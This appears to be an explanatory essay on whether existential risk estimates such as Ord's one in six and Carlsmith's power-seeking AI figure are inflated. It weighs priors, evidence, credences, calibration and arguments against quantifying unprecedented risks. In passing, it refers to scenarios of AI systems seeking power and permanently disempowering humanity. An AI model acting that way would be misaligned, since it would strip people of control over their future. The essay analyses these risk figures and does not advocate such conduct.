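# Replies to the Charge That Existential Risk Estimates Are Inflated

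## The risk figures and the charge of inflation

An existential risk estimate is the probability someone assigns to human extinction, or to another disaster that would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Many of the best-known estimates come from people in or near effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to benefit others as much as possible. For example, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six in his book *The Precipice* (2020). Critics charge that published figures like this one are inflated, meaning that they are much higher than the evidence warrants.

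Funding follows the risk estimates to some extent. Pierson and Gibert say in *David Thorstad*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, that Open Philanthropy, the movement's main funder, increased its grants on global catastrophic risks by 700% between 2019 and 2022.

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability between 0 and 1. Ord's one in six is a credence, because we can't observe many Earths over a century to measure how often catastrophe occurs. A prior is the credence a person holds before considering particular evidence. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or any other permanent destruction of most of humanity's potential, such as a world dictatorship that never ends. Extinction risk is narrower because it includes only the chance that all humans die.

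People often confuse existential risk with extinction risk. On the podcast, Gibert described Ord's figure as a one in six chance of extinction before 2100, though Ord was estimating existential catastrophe of every kind. The confusion matters because some evidence bears on only one of them. Humans live on every continent, which makes it harder to kill them all but does little to rule out a permanent dictatorship.

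### The figures

Ord gave a separate estimate for each hazard. These are his main ones:

| Source of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate for the next hundred years |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| All natural hazards together | 1 in 10,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen hazards of human making | 1 in 30 |
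| Unaligned artificial intelligence (AI) | 1 in 10 |
| All sources | 1 in 6 |

"Unaligned" AI means AI whose goals conflict with human interests. Ord meant all these numbers as rough estimates and attached caveats to them. AI accounts for more than half of the total, and most of the rest comes from engineered pandemics and unforeseen hazards. The dangers with a long scientific literature contribute very little. Without asteroids, climate change and nuclear war, his total would still have been about one in six.

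The other figure that critics discuss most comes from Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimated the probability that AI systems with faulty objectives would seek power and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He broke this scenario into six premises, gave each a probability, and arrived at about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%. He called the original figure "highly-unstable" and subjective, and said he cared less about the number than about laying out the arguments for others to debate.

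Ord's one in ten for AI is similar to Carlsmith's revised estimate, but Carlsmith's deadline is about fifty years earlier, and he counts only the route to an AI catastrophe that he describes. His estimate is therefore, if anything, the more pessimistic of the two.

### The critics

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has made the inflation charge at greatest length. He came to the subject through a three-year postdoctoral fellowship at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research institute with ties to effective altruism. His contract there required him to spend half his time on longtermism, the view that in many important decisions, effects on the far future matter most. He told Pierson and Gibert that he admires the movement's work on poverty and global health and has never been a member. He is a consequentialist, meaning he judges actions by their results, and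 he accepts much of the moral theory that longtermists rely on but disputes their risk estimates.

Thorstad makes most of his case against the figures in "Exaggerating the risks", a series on his blog, Reflective Altruism. According to his outline, included in an audio edition from The Nonlinear Library, Parts 2 to 5 deal with climate change, Parts 6 to 8 with Carlsmith's report, and Part 9 begins a run on biological risk. *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (Thorstad, 2023) continues that run by turning to Ord's treatment of engineered pandemics. Thorstad says he uses a blog because academic journals want replies to academic work, and the people who publish high estimates have seldom argued for them in journals.

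When pressed for his own estimate, Thorstad has said he would go a couple of orders of magnitude below Ord, to around one in 600. He says he concentrates on extinction partly because much of the movement's spending aims to prevent it and partly because his models become unmanageable once they include other catastrophes. This leaves out other existential catastrophes, and he grants that someone who thought them likely and severe, but extinction unlikely, could still have a case worth considering.

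Some people inside the movement also doubt the figures. In the comments on *The Precipice Revisited*, a later forum post by Ord, Vasco Grilo put the annual chance that nuclear war kills everyone at about six in a trillion. By his reckoning, that is some 840,000 times lower than the existential risk that Ord's book implies. Another commenter objected that such a low number requires extreme confidence in one model. The objection has force, because even a person who gave Ord's figure a weight of one in a thousand would reach an estimate more than 800 times as high as Grilo's. Grilo answered that the weight given to a model should depend on how plausible its predictions are, and that the record of past wars counts against a high figure. Critics who agree that Ord's estimate is too high can therefore differ from each other by far more than Thorstad differs from Ord.

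Other sceptics have no tie to effective altruism. Pierson observed that professional philosophers outside the movement tend to be very sceptical of its debates about AI. To illustrate this, Thorstad read out a journal editor's rejection of one of his own papers. The editor thought the arguments Thorstad was criticising ranged from "silly napkin math to speculative metaphysics", and worried that even a rebuttal would lend them legitimacy. This is evidence of philosophers' attitudes, but it does not show that any particular figure is wrong, and Thorstad acknowledges that some very good philosophers take the risks seriously.

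### Four charges

Critics tend to make several complaints at once, and a reply to one of them can leave the rest standing.

The most basic complaint is that high estimates of existential risk are implausible even before anyone examines the case for them. Thorstad's post *Epistemics* (Part 6) takes its title from the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. It opens with a passage by a writer who had read about UFO sightings and felt forced to give substantial weight to the idea that secret groups, on Earth or beyond it, explain some of them. A reader who finds that conclusion absurd will suspect the reasoning behind it, even without spotting the error. Thorstad uses "extraordinary" to mean implausible, and he counts high estimates of existential risk as extraordinary claims.

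Thorstad has some facts to support this. Many species survive for millions of years. A species that lasts one million years, or 10,000 centuries, has an average extinction risk of about one in 10,000 per century. A species that faced a one in six risk every century would more likely than not be extinct within four centuries. Pandemics, a leading worry in the movement, are rarely known to have driven mammals extinct. Thorstad can name only one case, a species of rat on a single island.

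Ord would not dispute most of this, since he puts the risk from all natural hazards together at one in 10,000. He and Thorstad disagree about whether the record of natural hazards should set the prior for dangers that humans have only just begun to create. Thorstad admits that he cannot settle the point by argument. "All of the disagreement is about priors", he told Pierson and Gibert, and he and effective altruists eventually run out of reasons to give each other.

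Strong evidence can overcome a low prior, but critics also complain that too little evidence has been offered. Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Someone who starts at one in 10,000 needs a likelihood ratio of about 2,000 to reach one in six, while someone who starts at one in 100 needs only about 20. How much evidence is enough therefore depends heavily on the prior, so the complaints about the evidence and the prior are hard to separate in practice.

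Thorstad compared Ord's estimate of one in 1,000 for climate change with John Halstead's report *Climate change and longtermism*, and concluded that large estimates of near-term existential risk from climate have no credible scientific basis. Halstead found that current policies most likely lead to about 2.7°C of warming, where 4°C had once seemed likely, and he put the chance of 4°C at around 5%. However, a commenter on *The Precipice Revisited* noted that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, now expects serious harms to begin at lower temperatures than it did in 2014. Even if Thorstad is entirely right about climate, Ord's total hardly changes, because climate is a very small part of it. The example still matters because outsiders can test Ord's judgement on climate, and it gives some reason to look harder at his estimates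 for risks they cannot test.

Thorstad has a further complaint about those rows, which he calls regression to the inscrutable. He says that as the better-understood dangers turn out to be small, effective altruists place growing confidence in "the least evidentially and scientifically tractable risks". His plainest example concerns pandemics. When he asks how an engineered disease could kill everyone or permanently ruin civilisation, people in the movement tell him that the details are too dangerous to share. He once asked a senior effective altruist why, in that case, they had not told the CIA, and got no answer.

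Pierson suggested an innocent explanation. If researchers can show that asteroids and climate change pose little existential risk, then whatever risk remains must come from sources that are harder to study. Thorstad agrees, but he objects to keeping the total estimate fixed as known dangers are ruled out. Suppose a person lists ten possible causes of catastrophe and gives each an independent 1% chance, for a total of just under 10%. Research then rules out nine of them. If the person has separate grounds for believing in the 10% total, they should assign nearly all of it to the tenth cause. Without separate grounds, the total falls to 1%. And if the person reached all ten estimates through the same habits of thought, then the nine failures are a reason to trust the tenth estimate less, and the total should drop below 1%. Thorstad takes this last view.

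The complaint fits some figures much better than others. Ord's estimate of one in 30 for unforeseen hazards is easy to criticize this way, because nobody can describe how an unforeseen hazard works. The complaint is harder to apply to Carlsmith, who specifies a mechanism and puts a probability on every step. A critic may think his probabilities are too high, but that is again a complaint about evidence.

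The last of the four charges is that people overstate the value of reducing the risk, whatever the size of the risk. Longtermists often estimate the number of future people by multiplying how long humanity could live in a region by how many people the region could support. Thorstad reports that Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, two philosophers who defend longtermism, hold that any reasonable estimate must be at least 10<sup>24</sup> people. He objects that people no longer have as many children as their resources allow. Richer countries generally have lower birth rates, and he cites about 1.6 children per woman in the United States, when a stable population needs slightly more than two. If the future contains far fewer people than these regions could support, preventing extinction saves far fewer lives than such estimates imply.

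That argument gives no reason to doubt Ord's estimate of one in six. Thorstad also has a second argument about value, which is strongest if Ord's figure is right. If humanity faces a 15 or 20% risk in every century, it probably won't survive for long, so getting it safely through this century secures only a short future. Longtermists can avoid this conclusion by adopting the time of perils hypothesis, the claim that risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. A critic can therefore accept the published probabilities but reject the importance that longtermists attach to them, or do the reverse.

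### Direct and indirect replies

The inflation charge proper concerns probability, so it draws on the first three complaints and leaves value aside. It rests on three premises:

- A published risk figure should be no higher than a reasonable prior and the available evidence together support.
- A reasonable prior for existential catastrophe within a century is very low.
- The evidence that anyone has offered is too weak to raise that prior to anything like the published figures.

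If all three hold, the figures are much too high.

To reply directly to the critics, one must deny at least one of these premises, though the reply may still fail. Someone who argues that the survival record of other species is a bad guide to the dangers of new technology denies the second premise, and someone who makes a detailed case that AI systems will seek power denies the third.

Someone who replies indirectly accepts the premises, at least for the sake of argument, but maintains that the practical conclusion still holds. A defender of Ord might say that a one in 600 chance of losing everything would still justify a great deal of spending. That could well be true, and it would be a good reason to fund the work, but it would not justify publishing an estimate of one in six.

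Thorstad gets indirect replies whenever he presents a paper. Someone in the audience asks whether they could accept his point and remain a longtermist. On population, for instance, they might allow only a one in 100 million chance that the vast estimates are correct, then argue that the future is large enough to justify longtermism even after that discount. He agrees that this can work against a single objection, but he worries that the same people give the same answer to each further objection without adding up their concessions.

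## What an honest subjective credence claims

One reply to the inflation charge is that nobody offered the figures as measurements. Ord and Carlsmith reported what they believed and told readers that they were doing so. The reply has three steps:

- The published figures are credences, and the people who published them presented them as credences.
- A credence reports a belief, so it is inflated only if it is higher than the person's actual belief.
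- Ord and Carlsmith stated their actual beliefs, so their figures are not inflated.

Critics call an estimate "inflated" when it is higher than the evidence warrants, so a person can sincerely hold an inflated estimate.

### Ord's caveats

Michael Aird's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the main warnings Ord attached to his table. Ord asked readers not to take the numbers as "completely objective" or precise, and said that they should show the right order of magnitude. In the caption he added that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". If that also applies to the total, his one in six could be anywhere from one in 18 to one in two. Thorstad's estimate of one in 600 is about 33 times lower than the bottom of that range, so the caveat doesn't explain the difference.

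In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord separated the scientific numbers in his book, such as astronomers' estimates of asteroid impacts, from the table, where he had tried to "cordon off" his subjective estimates. He did not expect his few pages on each risk to compel a reader to accept his number. Ord therefore agrees with a critic who says that the book doesn't prove a one in 30 risk from engineered pandemics, but they disagree about whether the evidence permits a figure that high.

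Ord's estimates also allow for the efforts he expects people to make to reduce the risks, so critics can't object that he forgot people would respond to danger. If humanity carried on mostly ignoring the risks, he would put the total at about one in three. He compared our situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which we will probably remove. Allowing for these efforts adds another judgement to the estimate, because Ord has to guess how much they will reduce the risk.

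A data scientist argues in *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* that a probability in a public argument needs only the right psychological effect. One in six has that effect, on this account, whereas people might ignore one in 100 and either panic at one in three or dismiss it. The article gives no evidence that Ord chose his number for its effect, and there is some evidence that he didn't. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) wrote that he would "love to be pinned down" so that others could see whether his estimates needed improving. Four years later, in *The Precipice Revisited*, he judged that the risk from climate change was falling and that the risk of nuclear war had risen.

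Carlsmith was even more open about how weak his number was. He reported that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was thinking about. When he used low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. Someone who wanted only to alarm readers would have had little reason to publish these ranges.

### Credences as bets

Open Philanthropy gave the reviewers of Carlsmith's report a definition of such probabilities in terms of bets. It appears in a footnote to the instructions in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, the questionnaire completed by Aschenbrenner (2021). Suppose you can choose between two tickets, one that pays $10,000 if some event occurs and one that pays $10,000 if a ten-sided die lands on 1. If you would choose the die ticket, you think the event is less than 10% likely.

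Carlsmith's first premise, for example, is that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan, understand power and outperform the best humans at tasks such as science or military strategy. He gave this a 65% chance. Suppose he can choose between a ticket that pays $10,000 if the premise comes true and one that pays $10,000 if he draws a red ball from a bag of 100. If 60 of the balls are red, he should take the AI ticket, because it gives him a 65% chance of the prize instead of 60%. If 70 are red, he should take the other ticket. On this definition, a credence of 65% means that he should have no preference if 65 are red.

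The statistician Frank Anscombe and the mathematician Robert Aumann turned such comparisons into a theorem, which *A definition of subjective probability* sets out. They distinguished roulette lotteries, whose chances everyone knows, from horse lotteries, whose chances nobody knows. Each horse lottery pays out in roulette tickets, so that the holder receives ticket R<sub>i</sub> if horse i wins. If the person's preferences are consistent enough, there are numbers p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub> and so on, none negative and together summing to 1, such that:

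value of the horse lottery = p<sub>1</sub>u(R<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>u(R<sub>2</sub>) + …

Here u(R<sub>i</sub>) is the value of each roulette ticket to the person, and the numbers p<sub>i</sub> are the person's credences.

The method assumes that a prize is worth the same whatever the outcome, but $10,000 would be worthless after human extinction. Even someone who thought extinction 90% likely should prefer the ticket on the ten-sided die, since only the die could pay them anything useful. A ticket that pays if humanity survives doesn't work either. It pays in every case where money is useful, so everyone should prefer it to a die, whatever they believe about the risk. Understanding Uncertainty's *Subjective degree of belief*, a web page about probability, adds that people are often unwilling to bet at all, even hypothetically.

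Elliott's *The Measurement of Subjective Probability* describes "decision-theoretic" approaches, which measure belief through choices, and "epistemic" approaches, which compare beliefs directly with each other. On an epistemic approach, Ord's one in ten for AI means that he is as confident of a catastrophe as he is that a ten-sided die will land on 1, which doesn't depend on anyone being able to collect on a bet.

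The number therefore has a definite meaning even though it is subjective. The data scientist who discussed Ord's one in six suggests reading such probabilities mainly as a ranking of what is more and less likely. But dividing every figure in Ord's table by 100 would leave the ranking unchanged. The inflation charge is about the size of the figures, so defending only the ranking does not answer it.

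### Sincerity, coherence, calibration and support

A credence can be good or bad in at least four ways:

- It is sincere if the stated number matches what the person believes.
- It is coherent with the person's other credences if together they obey the rules of probability.
- It is calibrated if events that the person calls 10% likely happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for other percentages.
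- It has evidential support if it is no higher or lower than a reasonable prior and the available evidence warrant.

Someone with incoherent credences can accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance to rain tomorrow and an 80% chance to no rain. By those credences, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains is worth 30 cents, and a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry is worth 80 cents. If they buy both at those prices, they spend $1.10 and get back $1 whether or not it rains.

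Ord's and Carlsmith's estimates are fairly coherent. Ord's full table includes a one in 50 risk from other human-made hazards, such as dystopias and nanotechnology. With that row included, and if his hazards are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 18%, close to his total of one in six. Carlsmith restated his six-premise argument with three premises, gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, and again arrived at about 5%. But he had tried to keep his numbers consistent, so the match is not independent evidence that 5% is right.

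A person can be sincere and coherent and still be badly wrong. Suppose a forecaster called Ines predicts floods in 60 riverside towns. Every January for ten years, she gives each town a one in six chance of flooding that year. She means it, and would as happily bet on a flood as on an ordinary die landing on six. Her credences are also coherent, since she gives each town a five in six chance of staying dry, and two unconnected towns a one in 36 chance of both flooding. If she were calibrated, there would have been about 100 floods across her 600 predictions, but there were only six. She also had poor evidence from the start, because she formed her view after watching a documentary and never looked at local records, which showed about one flood per town per century.

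If a critic tells Ines that her figures are inflated, she can truthfully answer that she believes them, but the critic never denied that she does.

We can't check Ord's calibration the way we can check Ines's. A commenter under Aird's post pointed out that the table has too few events for a test, and that many of them are very unlikely or far off. One could test Ord on other questions, preferably in several subjects to see how much his calibration varies, and hope that the result carries over. Without such a test, nobody knows whether his figures are calibrated, so critics are left to argue about whether the evidence supports them. They can do that without a track record, just as a critic could have shown Ines the flood records in her first January.

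Ord claims more than that his estimate is sincere. In a passage from the book that Aird later added to the comments, Ord defines the probability of an existential catastrophe as "the credence humanity should have", given our best evidence. He therefore accepts the first premise of the inflation charge, that a figure should be justified by the evidence. Someone who defends one in six as merely an honest report of Ord's state of mind defends a weaker claim than Ord made and does not answer the charge about evidence.

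### What "off by a factor of three" means

It is less obvious how an honestly reported belief can be "off" by a factor of three than how a thermometer can be wrong about the temperature. Commenters on Aird's post suggest several answers.

Ord may have been predicting how his own mind could change. The commenter who raised calibration took him to mean that new information might well move him by a factor of three, but probably no further. This reading has a surprising consequence. If a person is consistent, their present credence equals the average of the credences they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose Ord expects new evidence to move his one in ten for AI either up to three in ten or down to one in 30. If he thought these equally likely, the average would be one in six. To have a credence of one in ten now, he must think the fall three times as likely as the rise:

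(1/4 × 3/10) + (3/4 × 1/30) = 1/10

He should then expect to lower his estimate. That wouldn't make one in ten too high today, because a rise, though less likely, would be much larger than the fall.

The same commenter also suggested that the factor of three comes from rounding. Many figures in the table are powers of ten, and rounding to the nearest power of ten (on a logarithmic scale) changes a number by a factor of at most the square root of ten, or about 3.2. This explanation fits the one in 1,000 for climate change but not the one in 30 for engineered pandemics, which is not a power of ten.

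Ord could also have meant that his credence might differ by a factor of three from the one the evidence supports. This reading fits his own definition of probability best, and it makes the caveat a fairly bold claim. Aird found it surprisingly precise, because he thought a person could reasonably remain unsure of the order of magnitude even after years of research. He also noticed that the possible errors are lopsided, since a risk of one in ten could be 100 times lower but not 100 times higher. The caveat surprised him even more because Ord had argued elsewhere that people should allow for the chance that their models are wrong. Aird granted that Ord might have meant only that an error by a factor of three would be unsurprising and a larger one still possible.

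Carlsmith's changes of mood are harder to fit into any of these readings. He might have published 1% on one day and 10% on another, and both figures would have been sincere. If his evidence was the same on both days, it can't have supported both equally well. A person who wants a steadier number can ask what they would believe after long reflection. Carlsmith suggests this in a footnote on a related problem. Instead of being 50% sure that your credence exceeds 90%, he says, you can be 50% sure that it would exceed 90% after six months of thought.

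### Anchoring on published numbers

Aird also worried that readers would anchor on Ord's estimates, staying too close to the first numbers they saw. He knew of no other single source that covered the risks nearly as fully. Just learning Ord's views had moved his own "quite significantly", he wrote, because Ord was very intelligent and had thought about the subject for much longer. Deferring to someone for those reasons can be reasonable, but it makes later agreement with them less informative.

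Suppose a researcher would privately put the total risk at one in 100, then reads Ord, moves halfway towards his one in six on a logarithmic scale, and publishes an estimate of about one in 25. A reader who treats her figure and Ord's as independent counts Ord's judgement twice, even though everyone has been honest. Aird saw the same problem with the closest earlier source, an informal survey from 2008. Its results were roughly similar to Ord's for the total, AI and engineered pandemics, but it came from the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre where Ord worked. Carlsmith reported a similar difficulty. Most of the people he talked to about AI risk already worried about it, and he expected this to affect his judgement in ways he could not fully correct.

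Aird still thought it was good on balance that Ord had published the table. He later compiled a database of existential risk estimates because he thought readers who see many views are less likely to copy one, though he wasn't sure of this. Ord's figure made headlines, and the Australian politician Andrew Leigh used it in a speech, so it reached people who may never have seen Ord's caveats.

### Existential risk and extinction risk

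Some defenders say critics compare unlike things, because existential risk includes outcomes that people survive. Wiblin, like Gibert, took Ord to be estimating extinction, and in the interview he introduced the table as a list of extinction chances. Ord answered that his one in six also covers an irrevocable collapse of civilisation. He dates a catastrophe from when humanity can no longer avoid losing its potential, so warming that became unstoppable this century could count even if the worst effects came later. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, defines an existential risk as the risk of an existential catastrophe, so its size depends on what counts as one.

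Vasco Grilo encountered this defence on the Effective Altruism Forum when he guessed that Ord's one in 1,000 for climate change was much higher than the median expert's estimate of the chance that warming would kill everyone. Another commenter warned him not to confuse extinction risk with existential risk. Warming might return humanity to a pre-industrial state, and people might never rebuild industry, perhaps because their ancestors had already burned the most accessible coal. That would be an existential catastrophe without extinction. However, the commenter recalled that Ord had largely dismissed the worry about coal.

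Grilo replied that the concept is so vague that estimates can differ by orders of magnitude even when everyone uses the same definition. Carlsmith also found it vague. Ord deliberately left open how to measure humanity's potential, and one obvious measure is the expected value of the future. But if a catastrophe is any large drop in that value, then, oddly, learning that the universe is much smaller than we thought could be a catastrophe.

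Grilo also thought the wider definition could make the risk smaller. If humans died out, another species might eventually build something equally promising, in which case the loss would not be permanent. He assumed that this would take 66 million years on average, the time since the last mass extinction, and that Earth would remain habitable for another billion years. On his model, the chance that no such recovery occurs is e<sup>−1000/66</sup>, or about one in four million. This result deserves little weight because he based the average wait on a single case. Ord would probably not count such a recovery anyway, because he extends "humanity" only to new moral agents that we give rise to.

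The wider definition could explain much of the disagreement about climate change, since it is easier to imagine warming that ruins civilisation than warming that kills everyone. A defender would still need evidence that the ruin would be permanent. Either way, climate change is too small a part of Ord's total estimate of one in six to affect the dispute over that figure.

The definition might explain more of the gap between Ord's and Thorstad's estimates if Thorstad's one in 600 refers to extinction alone. If extinction makes up half of Ord's existential risk, his figure for extinction is one in 12, still 50 times Thorstad's. If it makes up a tenth, his figure is one in 60, or ten times Thorstad's. The definition explains the whole gap only if extinction makes up about 1% of Ord's total.

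Engineered pandemics make such a small share hard to believe. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he considers them a far greater risk than natural pandemics because someone might deliberately try to wipe out humanity. He puts the risk of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at one in 30. If only one in 20 of those catastrophes killed everyone, the risk of extinction from engineered pandemics alone would be one in 600, as much as Thorstad allows for all hazards combined.

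The definition could matter much more for AI. Ord and Carlsmith both describe humanity losing control of its future, which people might survive. Aird listed five kinds of AI catastrophe, including systems that seize power for their own ends and systems that faithfully serve a malicious owner, and he couldn't tell which of them Ord had counted in his one in ten estimate. A critic could grant that most of these outcomes fall short of extinction and still ask what evidence supports a one in ten chance of any of them.

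## Whether to put numbers on unprecedented catastrophes

Some critics object to putting any number on existential risks. They argue that an existential catastrophe has never happened, so no evidence could support one in ten or any other figure. This objection goes further than the inflation charge and is hard to reconcile with it, because a critic who calls Ord's estimate too high must think the evidence favours a lower one. If the evidence supports no figure, it doesn't support Thorstad's one in 600 either.

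### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), make a detailed case of this kind about AI. Their argument has five premises:

- A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: with the frequency of similar past events, with a reliable model, or with personal judgement backed by a good track record.
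- Nothing in the past is similar enough to extinction caused by AI to supply a frequency.
- Nobody has a theory of technology and politics reliable enough to supply a model.
- Nobody can check whether a forecaster is good at judging this risk.
- Governments should not restrict people's freedom on the strength of numbers that nobody can justify to them.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on these probabilities. Their last premise is about political legitimacy, and they don't object to such forecasts in academic research or private decisions. Someone could therefore accept their whole argument and still personally put the risk at one in ten. They suspect that published forecasts tend to be too high, but say that nobody can know for sure.

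The premise about past events concerns the reference class, the set of similar cases from which a forecaster takes a frequency. Car insurers use the accident records of similar drivers. Choosing different drivers might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Forecasters had more trouble in 2015 predicting whether Greece would leave the euro. No country had ever left, but they could look at failed negotiations or at states that had withdrawn from international agreements. For AI, people have suggested the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or keep control of it.

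If they are right, one of Thorstad's arguments also fails. He supports his low prior partly with the long survival of other species, one of the reference classes they reject.

Scientists can model the risk from asteroids well because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. They can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Models of AI rest on much weaker assumptions. Several forecasts of when AI will match human abilities are based on the assumption that it will need about as much computation as a human brain, and on a guess about how much computation a brain performs. Even a correct forecast would not establish whether people would lose control of the AI.

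Carlsmith's six premises are a kind of model, but he had to supply their probabilities by judgement. Pandemic research shows how much such inputs matter. Several scientists have combined the chance of a laboratory infection with the chance of a biosecurity failure to estimate how likely influenza experiments are to start a pandemic. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, report that two of these estimates differ by a factor of more than ten million, although both came from the same model.

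That leaves judgement, which people normally test with a track record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Her record gives us no reason to believe her, because skill with elections may not carry over to aliens. Narayanan and Kapoor think the same is true of forecasts of AI catastrophe.

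Narayanan and Kapoor also make a mathematical argument about rare events. Imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they forecast, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability. The other does too, except that she reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Suppose both are scored by a common method, the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happened. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that if the two forecast different sets of events, each would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts before we could be 95% confident of seeing the better forecaster ahead. They conclude that no one can use a track record to show that a forecaster exaggerates very small risks.

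That conclusion is too strong. Most of the difficulty comes from giving the two forecasters different events, because luck on ordinary questions then hides the small difference between them. If they forecast the same events, about 100,000 are enough to tell them apart. An even easier test is to ignore the overall score and check only the events that someone called 1% likely. If each event's true chance was one in a million, almost certainly none of 500 would occur. If 1% was accurate and the events were independent, the chance of none occurring would be less than 1%. This test could therefore catch someone who habitually exaggerates small risks, but someone who passed it might still be bad at judging AI risk.

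Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring rules push uncertain forecasters towards high numbers. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be one in 10, one in 1,000 or one in 100,000. Under the usual rules, she gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about one in 30, even though her middle value is one in 1,000. But she should also use the average when she bets, so she isn't exaggerating by reporting it. A critic would do better to ask why she gives one in 10 a weight of one third.

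### Probabilities for events that happen once

Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with the best-known defence of such probabilities, Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He argues first that numbers are clearer than words. An expert might call it "very unlikely" that people will reach Pluto by 2050 and use the same words for reaching the Andromeda galaxy, though the second would require overturning known physics. "Unlikely" could also describe both a 5% and a 25% chance of reaching Mars, but a space agency might act differently on each.

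He then answers the complaint that giving a number implies more knowledge than anyone has. The chance of heads is 50% for a fair coin, and also for a coin you know is biased if you have no idea which way. The number describes how likely each outcome is, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports it can ask.

Alexander also argues that if Samotsvety, a forecasting team with an excellent record, puts the chance that a president will be impeached at 17%, an oil trader will do better over time by using that number than by picking one at random. Alexander sees no good reason to deny that 17% is the chance of impeachment. Success on questions like this shows that people can make useful forecasts of events that happen only once. It is weaker evidence about forecasts of AI, because presidents, parties and votes in Congress have a long history.

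Alexander accepts that people should treat their probabilities about AI as more tentative. He says someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should answer 50%. That answer depends on how the person divides up the possibilities. If they distinguish three futures, in which AI destroys the world, changes little or greatly improves life, the same reasoning gives one in three. Alexander doesn't need the 50% rule, because he thinks everyone knows something about the question. Most technologies have not destroyed the world, which suggests a low prior, though AI seems more dangerous than most.

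His essay is a good defence of giving a number. He mentions a 20% chance that AI will destroy all humans before 2100, but doesn't try to show that 20% is better supported than 2%. Narayanan and Kapoor can agree with nearly all of the essay because they object to the quality of the forecasts but accept that better ones are possible in principle.

A product manager at Metaculus, a forecasting website, replied to them directly, arguing that forecasts also help people see why they disagree. Suppose one person puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. Then a cyberattack that relies on AI shuts down the American power grid for a day. The first person, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises their estimate to one in 1,000. The second, who had given it an 80% chance, goes up only to 10.2%. Their reactions differ partly because the attack surprised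 only the first person.

However, the first person's numbers are inconsistent. If she gives the attack a 1% chance and would put the risk at one in 1,000 after it, her current estimate should be at least 1% of one in 1,000, or one in 100,000. Her stated estimate is ten times lower than that. This helps the manager's case, because nobody could have found the mistake if she had only called the risk "very unlikely".

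The manager's real example was Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The Metaculus community put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, when some news outlets were still predicting that Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a single success, on a question with many historical parallels and an answer within weeks. The manager also proposed tracking who is repeatedly surprised by progress in AI, and trusting them less. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour forecasting AI milestones. But Beard and colleagues see no obvious way to tell how success at short-term forecasting relates to success at long-term forecasting.

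The manager thought the exact spread of existential risk forecasts mattered less to policymakers than early warning signs and how much risk they are willing to accept. That is a reason to keep forecasting, but it doesn't support any of the published figures. The manager also noticed that Narayanan and Kapoor make forecasts of their own, such as that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and asked by how much. A reader of their essay similarly argued that if the risk is so uncertain, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it.

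### Does refusing to quantify mean giving zero weight?

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell thinks that people who refuse to estimate something usually end up ignoring it. In *Refusing to Quantify is Refusing to Think (about trade-offs)*, he reasons as follows:

- We have limited resources, so we can't avoid trading some values off against others.
- Without numbers, people make these trade-offs by gut feeling.
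- Gut feeling gives no weight to things that don't move us.
- A rough estimate is usually closer to the truth than zero.

His main example is his $1,000 donation to a shrimp charity that, by his figures, prevents about 500 hours of severe suffering per dollar. Most people would dismiss the cause without doing a calculation, because shrimp don't arouse much sympathy. People might neglect extinction in the same way if they find it too strange to take seriously.

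Several commenters disagreed. One had seen analyses that were just gut feelings with numbers attached. Another said that someone who finds every estimate arbitrary has an option Chappell left out, which is to suspend judgement about an action's total effects and choose for other reasons, such as a moral view that doesn't depend on adding up consequences. Chappell replied that he was only attacking the claim that such things can't be quantified even in principle. He agreed that people shouldn't trust numbers blindly and that it can be reasonable to discount an estimate when the evidence for it is weak.

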